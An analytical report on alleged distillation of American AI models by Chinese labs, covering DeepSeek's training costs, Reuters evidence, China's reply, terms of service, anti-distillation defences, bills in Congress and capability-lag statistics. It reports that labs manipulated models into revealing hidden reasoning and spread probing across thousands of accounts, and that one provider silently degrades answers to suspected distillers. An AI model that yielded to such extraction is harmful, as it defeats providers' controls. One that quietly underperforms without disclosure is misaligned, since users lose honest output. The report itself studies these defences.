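The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips ran and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
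|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported chip-hours are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 2.664 million hours at full speed would give about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek would have needed about 35% of that speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. It also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster.

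DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, though many people quoted it as the cost of creating V3 from nothing. It also excludes wages, and includes the price of the chips only through the assumed rent. If V3's run took the same share of research compute spending as the final runs Denain and Wu examined at other companies, total research compute spending would be about $25 million to $58 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

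The agencies are therefore right that the figure leaves out the cost of any distilled data, since it leaves out all data costs. But adding the fees for distilled data would probably change the total very little. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2024. At that price, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000, under 2% of the published total, and the grey-market discounts that Uren describes would lower the bill further. Even 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. The research costs that DeepSeek openly excluded were probably a much larger omission.

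"True cost" could also mean what OpenAI or Anthropic spent to develop the teacher model. That sum would be far larger, but DeepSeek never paid it, and the American companies would have spent it anyway to serve their own customers. Their spending could help explain why V3 was so capable for its price, but it would not make that price inaccurate.

The breakdown also shows that a training cost reveals little about distillation. Post-training, the stage where most of a teacher's written answers would be used, accounts for $10,000, or 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek could have replaced every example at that stage with a rival's text and still quoted $5.6 million. DeepSeek says it did use distillation at this stage, but from its own models. An internal version of R1 generated the reasoning examples, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote answers on other subjects, which people then checked for accuracy.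 SecureWorld points out that the agencies use DeepSeek's own report to dispute the figure and offer no independent accounting.

### DeepSeek's account in *Nature*

DeepSeek said more about its data in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, along with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's answers. According to the supplementary material, turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 H800 hours, which cost $294,000 at the same $2 hourly rate. This figure, too, covers only chip time, and it excludes the cost of training the base model.

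DeepSeek said it pre-trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Any lab that collects text from the web now gets some distillation of this kind, intentionally or not. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the newly released V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Indirect and deliberate distillation could each explain this behaviour, so it is poor evidence for either.

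DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The strongest support for this is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples. But the web data used to train its base model could already have included o1's style of reasoning, so DeepSeek tried the same method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1. After reinforcement learning, this small model did better than GPT-4o on AIME problems.

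Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees and the lead author of the Zephyr experiment, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other labs' replications made it likely that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without them. That seems right for mathematics and code, where a computer can check answers. The replications are weaker evidence for legal drafting, creative writing and customer assistance, which have no such check and make up much of the agencies' list of what DeepSeek took.

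DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than the agencies' accusation. It covers reasoning examples from OpenAI and the base model's training data, while the agencies allege that DeepSeek collected many kinds of fine-tuning data from four American companies. DeepSeek didn't publish its full training set, so outsiders can't search it for a rival's text.

The accounts could all be partly true. DeepSeek employees could have written code to collect outputs from American models, as OpenAI alleges, and used the results for tests or for later models. The R1 released in January 2025 could still have learned most of its reasoning from reinforcement learning. The case for distillation is easier to make for the 2025 updates. Most of the teacher models on the agencies' list didn't exist earlier, and DeepSeek's statements in *Nature* about the original training data don't settle what went into the updates.

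### What Chinese organisations publish about their own work

Reuters looked for evidence in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and interviewed people in both countries, for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found that military researchers were training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

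*O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the example with the clearest numbers. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They also reported that a student model trained on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1 had outscored o1-preview, an early version of o1, on AIME. The paper appeared two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

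In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a larger process in which they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and then trained small Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the organising. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so a teacher model doesn't need to be the best available to be useful.

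A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query. A Chinese team pays for a difficult answer once, keeps it if it is useful, and can train any number of models on it.

These documents are better evidence than usage logs in one respect, because they describe what researchers did with a model's outputs, which a provider can rarely see. Researchers also have little reason to claim falsely that they used a rival country's model. Reuters also found companies developing software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing the training material, so the practice has spread well beyond universities.

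Reuters' examples are much weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models. The student models in them are mostly small or come from university projects, and 10,750 training examples are far fewer than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A company can publish a method for training small Qwen models and keep the data for its best model secret. The Alibaba paper makes it harder to believe that the company avoided using American models' outputs, but it can't show how much those outputs contributed to its flagship model.

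Three hundred documents chosen for their relevance also can't show how common the practice is in China or whether it is more common there than elsewhere. A similar search of American papers would find many examples. The s1 team, for example, used Gemini's reasoning traces, and the SWE-smith team used Claude's programming runs. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is widespread in other countries.

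In government documents, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for use across Chinese manufacturing, but according to Reuters the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. A manufacturer that shrinks an open Chinese model to inspect parts on an assembly line would be following this policy. The documents show official support for the technique, but not that officials knew about false accounts and hidden traffic.

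### China's reply

The two governments discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, was open to acting against actual theft, and made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, responded to Reuters, so only the American account of the exchange is available.

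China first responded directly on 27 July, after US officials threatened to investigate and sanction companies over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The Georgetown University centre that translated the statement noted a tension between the ministry's rejection of the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models and its argument that everyone does it.

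On the facts, the ministry argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality. A short gap limits how much text a lab can collect from a new teacher model. But a lab can start collecting as soon as the model is out, and fine-tuning on that text can be very quick. The lab can also have its base model ready and add the new teacher's examples at the end, or learn from the previous generation of American models. The timing is a better argument against the claim that a Chinese lab distilled all of its model's capabilities from the latest American model, but few people claim that.

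The charge of a double standard has some truth. Researchers at the American company Nvidia, for example, started their ProRL experiment from a model distilled from R1. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, whereas the agencies accuse Chinese companies of breaking terms of use and evading regional restrictions. The comparison is therefore a good argument against treating distillation itself as theft, but not against the complaint about access.

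After the September advisory, the commerce ministry again called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral practice through which models around the world learn from one another, and accused the US of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) also reported. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. That is an overstatement, because others can test a list of models, dates and methods, as the release dates show. But the agencies left readers to take most of the list on trust.

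The foreign ministry replied in more general terms. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that she did not address the allegations about particular companies or how they routed their requests. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. DeepSeek could have pointed out that most of the models it allegedly distilled came out after R1.

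People disagree more sharply about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That doesn't follow, since student models have beaten their teachers in controlled experiments. None of these people estimated how much distillation contributed. China was still contesting the accusations in October, when it objected to a US ban on DeepSeek's products in civilian federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government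 Systems* (2026).

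## Terms of service, access controls and their measured effects

No general law forbids distillation, so the American complaint against Chinese labs depends on what each provider's terms prohibit. Providers enforce those terms mostly by technical means, such as hiding their models' reasoning, blocking suspicious requests and closing accounts. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how well these measures work.

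### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bar customers from using their models to develop competing ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain the most detailed ban. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, customers building a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use those models or their outputs to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. The policy also prohibits attempts to extract hidden reasoning. It applies even to those who do this for someone else and never train a model themselves, such as data vendors.

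Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build a competing product, train competing models or resell access unless Anthropic approves. Google's terms for the Gemini API also prohibit developing models that compete with Google's.

All three allow some other kinds of training. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms let customers use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they didn't share those models with others. Customers could also fine-tune OpenAI's own models on its platform, which is authorised distillation when the examples come from a larger OpenAI model. The harder cases depend on what "competing" means. A general chat model that a university gives away for free might compete with Claude, while a hospital's model for sorting its own forms does not.

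If a customer breaches these terms, the provider has a clear right to close the account but little other recourse against a lab in China. To recover damages, the provider would have to show who was behind the false accounts and how much money it lost, then collect from a company that may have no American assets. Chinese courts have enforced a few American money judgments, but a provider could not count on that in a dispute like this. A lab that buys transcripts from a broker may never have accepted the provider's terms.

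Copyright and trade secret claims also face obstacles. The US Copyright Office says text written entirely by a machine has no copyright, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an output to the customer. LawAI thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law. It also warns that counting every breach of a website's terms as theft would leave no limit on what theft means.

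LawAI thinks the legal case is more serious if a lab used false identities or got around access limits, because that could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. This distinction follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The court held that a police officer did not violate the act when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A customer who trains on answers from a genuine account is in a somewhat similar position to the officer, unlike someone who gets in with a stolen key. Even a criminal charge would have little direct effect on engineers who stay in China.

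### What each control takes from the student

The technical controls work at different points, and most of them also affect people who have nothing to do with distillation.

| Control | What the student's lab loses | Cost to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | The exact steps that led to an answer | They can't check those steps either |
| Limits on editing earlier context | One way to recover hidden reasoning | Some have to rewrite their software |
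| Classifiers | Individual exchanges, or the hidden reasoning in them | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Identity checks and account bans | Accounts, and the time to replace them | Some have to prove who they are |
| Regional bans | Direct purchase | Ordinary users in those places lose access |
| Charges for blocked requests | Money spent on failed attempts | They pay for the provider's mistakes |

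OpenAI's comparison of students trained on full reasoning traces and on summaries gives some idea of what the first control removes. 日本時事新聞 reproduces the percentage scores on two security tests, with the students allowed about 520,000 tokens of output:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
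| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full traces helped on both tests, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, where the scores were 80.4% with them and 71.8% without. But on SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above the other student's score before its own reinforcement learning. The gap between the two students narrowed on that test and widened on ExploitBench. With only about 16,000 tokens of output, however, the student trained on summaries was ahead on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%. One plausible reason is that a student trained on full traces learns to work at length and does badly when it has to stop early. OpenAI used a single student model and says it will repeat the test with others.

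Even when its reasoning is hidden from the customer, a model halfway through a long task still needs what it worked out earlier. Anthropic's API therefore gives the customer's software an encrypted record of the reasoning to send back with the next request. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude turn such records back into readable text. OpenAI described a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, in which the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning without breaking the encryption.

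Both companies responded by tying the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are the same as when Claude wrote it. If they aren't, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. On several newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned therefore can't simply continue its saved transcripts from another account. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models discard reasoning that follows an edited message, and older models with weaker protection can't read a newer model's reasoning.

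The change inconveniences developers who have good reasons to edit a conversation. A programming agent may run for hours and accumulate more text than the model can process at once, so its software replaces old messages with a summary. Under the new rules, this can delete the model's reasoning. The model then has to redo it, so the developer pays for more tokens and waits longer, and the answer may be worse. Both companies now offer tools for shortening conversations without losing the latest reasoning.

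Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most distillation, and exempted older accounts on models such as Opus 5.5. The exemption spared existing customers a sudden change but left protection incomplete on the models many of them were using. The rule covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Classifiers, which are separate models that inspect traffic, can stop an exchange before the distilling lab gets anything from it. OpenAI uses one to detect requests that try to extract reasoning and another to detect reasoning in the output. The output classifier also checks what the model sends to outside tools, since hidden reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer. OpenAI also trained its models to refuse these requests, using attacks that had worked before as examples.

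The providers also look for groups of accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI about 16,000 requests in the campaign that it disclosed in September. They averaged about four requests each, too few to trigger a limit on individual users. OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. It now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

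Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic also clarified which people and businesses its regional ban covers, and OpenAI began to screen third-party services that give users direct access to its models. Companies that build OpenAI's models into a feature of their own app are exempt from this screening.

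### Outputs that teach less

A provider could also answer every request but make the answers less useful to a competitor. Anthropic announced something close to this with Fable 5 in June 2026. It said its safeguards would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without warning them or switching them to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

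Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. They make evasion harder, because someone who never sees a refusal doesn't know what to change. They also make errors harder to find, because a researcher whom the system mistakes for a competitor might conclude that the model is bad at the task.

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make the text itself a poor teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the next token x a probability p(x). Their method chooses tokens with probability proportional to

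exp( log p(x) / T + λ Δ(x) )

where T is the temperature, Δ(x) estimates how much a student would suffer from learning x, and λ sets how strongly that estimate counts. With λ at zero this is ordinary sampling.

Estimating Δ(x) would seem to require training a student on every possible token, but the researchers found a shortcut. Let θ be the student's parameters and g the direction in which its errors on some set of problems grow fastest. Training on x moves θ in the direction ∇ log q(x; θ), where q is the student's probability for x. The resulting change in the student's errors is proportional to the overlap between that direction and g, which is also the rate at which log q(x) changes as θ moves along g. So

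Δ(x) ≈ [ log q(x; θ + εg) − log q(x; θ) ] / ε

for a small ε. The provider needs only two fixed copies of a small model, one slightly damaged, and favours the tokens that the damaged copy likes more. It doesn't know which student its rival will train, so it uses a stand-in and hopes that the effect carries over.

In the experiments, the effect carried over to a student from a different model family. On a set of school mathematics problems, a student trained on the teacher's ordinary output solved about half, while one trained on the altered output solved about a quarter. The teacher's own accuracy hardly changed. Increasing λ further harmed the student more but also made the teacher worse, and paying customers would be using that teacher.

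Javaheri and colleagues object that researchers usually test defences like this immediately after distillation, which assumes the other lab stops training there. Some defences that looked effective then failed once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier evidence that a student mainly needs enough examples to start succeeding occasionally, so traces that are only half as useful may still be enough. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that work on batches of requests could do better than those that alter each answer.

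### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark could show where a student model's training text came from without affecting the student's performance. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is divided into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step. The teacher model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

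Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student picks up a weak form of the same preference. Suppose the student writes 10,000 tokens in contexts that the test hasn't already counted, and 52% are green. Chance alone would produce about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, so the probability of an excess of at least 200 is roughly 3 in 100,000. A few million tokens would reveal a much smaller bias. When the researchers could examine the student's weights, they detected watermarked training text with a chance of error below 1 in 100,000, even if it made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

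Unlike usage logs, a watermark in a released model would be evidence of what the lab trained on. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which makes it easier to test for a watermark.

A watermark test wouldn't settle every case. Watermarked answers also end up on public web pages, so a lab that never sent the provider a request could absorb some of them by accident. A negative result is also weak evidence that a lab didn't train on the provider's answers, because the watermark can be removed. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewriting the training text or correcting the student's output could remove the inherited signal, and that correcting the output took little computation and preserved what the student had learned.

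### The measured reductions

OpenAI's results are the more controlled of the two sets. OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker. The models had only the information an outside user would have, and could change their approach as the target responded. The table shows their average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
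|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would now need 500 tries to get the reasoning from an earlier question, up from about two, and 111 to get it from the current question, up from about four. Both the model and its defences changed between the columns, so some of the improvement may come from the model itself. OpenAI has since applied some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra.

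Real attackers look for techniques that work and reuse those, rather than repeating average attempts. Anthropic reports that one lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, a test of that size would find about 24 successes. How much a lab gains from them depends on how quickly the provider notices, which a test of individual attempts doesn't measure.

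Anthropic's figures are for actual traffic. In October it said early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the underlying measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure therefore describes hidden reasoning. A lab that lost access to 99% of that reasoning could still collect final answers, summaries and grades, each of which has some value for training.

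The count also depends on what Anthropic can detect. Any traffic it misses both before and after adding controls makes the true reduction smaller than the reported one. Suppose distillers originally extracted 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic detected 80. If its controls removed 99% of the detected part and left the rest alone, 20.8 units would remain, a true reduction of 79%. If the labs then moved another 20 units into traffic that Anthropic didn't recognise, the true reduction would fall to 59%, while the reported figure stayed at 99%. The 80 is an invented number, and new controls may also stop traffic that nobody had detected.

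According to 日本時事新聞, the measurement covers reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some campaigns may have ended during the period for unrelated reasons, so a drop in extraction isn't necessarily the effect of a new defence.

Even if the 99% figure is accurate, a lab could still have plenty of material. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba is about 1.5 million. At 50 exchanges per task, as assumed earlier, that would cover 30,000 programming tasks, six times as many as in the SWE-smith experiment. If the defences removed 90%, the rest would cover 300,000. The first few thousand good examples tend to help most, so the student model should lose much less capability than the percentage suggests. It could lose more if the defences remove the hardest and longest traces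 first, which a token count wouldn't show.

### Who pays for the defences

Anthropic puts its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks by mistake, below 0.1%. This is negligible for someone who asks a few questions a day. But if errors were independent, an agent that makes 500 requests in one job would have up to a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. Errors probably cluster among customers whose work resembles distillation, such as people who study how models reason, so the rate would be much higher for them and lower for everyone else.

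Anthropic lists two other drawbacks. Some developers had to change their software, and customers pay for blocked requests. The charge makes large-scale probing more expensive for a lab that pays its own bills, but it is less of a deterrent to someone using a stolen card. It is also hard to justify when a request is blocked by mistake. OpenAI's November document gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI got its very low extraction rates by refusing more ordinary requests.

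The provider also gives up revenue. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 and Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's three months of traffic would have been worth roughly $40 million to $95 million. The real figure could easily be a tenth as large, because many exchanges were probably shorter and Anthropic would not have kept all the money from stolen cards and keys. Blocking the traffic would also free computation that Anthropic could sell to someone else whenever its chips are busy.

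### Where blocked labs go

A lab that loses access to one model can usually get its data elsewhere. When Anthropic banned the first large group of accounts Alibaba was using, nearly 5,000 of them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. The move must have taken some time and money, but Alibaba was still using the same teacher model.

Zhipu's move from Fable to other models was a larger concession. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model specifically because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. The controls on Fable seem to have protected Fable but done much less to keep American models' cybersecurity skills out of Zhipu's training data. Zhipu used Opus mainly for grading, so its loss from the switch depends largely on how good the other lab's model was.

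Buying transcripts, as SenseTime did to get its Claude data, is harder to prevent. The original requests may come from an ordinary programmer, whose usage would not trigger a classifier that looks for distillation, and the sale happens later on someone else's computer. Hiding the model's reasoning still helps, because the transcript contains only what the programmer could see.

The least protected leading model therefore limits what the whole industry's controls can achieve. OpenAI now exchanges signs of distillation with other providers and has urged them to agree on common standards for penalties. A lab that can't get what it wants from any closed model can still use an open one. It then loses whatever advantage the closed models have, which for some skills may be very small.

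### The April memo and the bills in Congress

Sanctions are meant to reach the company behind the accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how Congress and the White House acted in the same week of April 2026. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The next day the White House science office released NSTM-4, in which Kratsios set out the government's information about foreign distillation campaigns. The memo made the accusation official policy but could not create new penalties.

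Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced a House bill on distillation attacks on 15 April, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that the Commerce Department would assess which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models or supplied the fraudulent accounts. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and stop Americans from dealing with it. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and a voluntary way for companies to share information.

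The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, supports the bill with amendments. It wants Congress to clearly distinguish fraudulent extraction from distilling a lawfully bought or licensed model. It gives the example of the US government, which has a reason to retrain models for military use because commercial ones refuse up to 98% of some operational queries. Without that distinction, the government could be condemning a practice abroad that it uses itself.

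The Senate has its own bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252). Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced it on 5 August with the Democrat Andy Kim and two other senators. It went to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is a sponsor. A third bill, with sponsors from both parties and both chambers, would make it easier for AI companies to warn one another. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff announced it in July in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

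On 20 November OpenAI was still asking for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities, and for stricter export controls on chips. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The Entity List alone may do little to deter distillation. The Commerce Department added SenseTime to it in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both for other reasons, and Anthropic accuses both companies of distilling Claude in 2026. A company already on the list has less to lose from being named again. Blocking sanctions would threaten a company like Alibaba, which has foreign investors and international business, far more than a startup that sells mostly in China. They would also hurt American investors and customers, which gives a president reason to hesitate.

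### Whether blocking is practical

Uren concludes that America won't beat the distillation ecosystem, and Lambert also considers blocking impractical. The grey market that Uren describes would exist even without distillation, because most of its customers want cheap access to good models. A lab collecting training data can also send ordinary requests, such as "fix this bug", that look the same as any other customer's. Providers still have to show customers the model's answers, even if they make its reasoning harder to get.

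Blocking most attempts at distillation may not be enough, because a student model may still get much of the benefit from a small share of the stronger model's text. The defences also continue to burden honest customers, who can switch to a provider with fewer restrictions.

A control can be worth having even if it only makes distillation slower and more expensive. A lab that needs 500 attempts for each trace must manage more accounts, pay for more failures and risk detection more often. If it gets useful reasoning from a model six months late, the model's owner may have already replaced it. Grey-market transcripts contain whatever programmers happened to ask, which is a poor substitute for choosing the problems that a student model needs most.

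Both positions accept that some distillation will continue, and they disagree mostly about how much a partial barrier weakens the student. There is still little evidence that it does much harm. The providers have shown that less hidden reasoning leaks from their models, but the only direct evidence that this makes students worse comes from a few of their own experiments, and Javaheri and colleagues found that further training could make up the difference. A lab cut off from good traces would have to do more reinforcement learning on its own chips, so if the controls work, the labs with the least compute should fall behind first. The strictest controls date only from autumn 2026, and many of the models now on sale were trained on text that labs collected before then.

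## What cross-lab statistics show about compute and capability

If tighter access controls weaken student models, the effect should eventually show up in comparisons between labs. Most of those comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. The index assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that its score on a benchmark depends only on C and two properties of the benchmark:

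expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

D is the capability a model needs to score 50% on a test, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits all the values of C, D and a together, so it can compare models that were evaluated on different tests. On the resulting scale, which has an arbitrary zero point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

A single score such as ECI works best for models that are about equally good at everything. If a student model learned coding but little else from a strong teacher, its ECI depends partly on how many of the benchmarks used to score it test coding.

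### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points between 1 January and 28 May 2026. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

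The four-month estimate is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refits the index many times on resampled benchmark scores. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch requires the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The choice of test may also partly explain why the Chinese lag looks longer than the open-weight lag, although the two groups overlap.

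Under the stricter count, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five months behind closed models when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, a level closed models had passed on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an average over a few months depends a good deal on release dates.

Two later estimates cover Moonshot's newer models. In July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI for Kimi K3 and also placed it on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days since a proprietary model had first reached the same score.

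| Follower | Date or period | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Days since a proprietary model reached its score | 93 days |
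| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Days since a proprietary model reached its score | 177 days |

In the same month, Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is unusually good at. The ECI gives more credit for hard benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

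All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and projects that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Moonshot's own trend gives about eight and a half months. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that a follower with a short backward lag can still take much longer than that lag to reach today's frontier.

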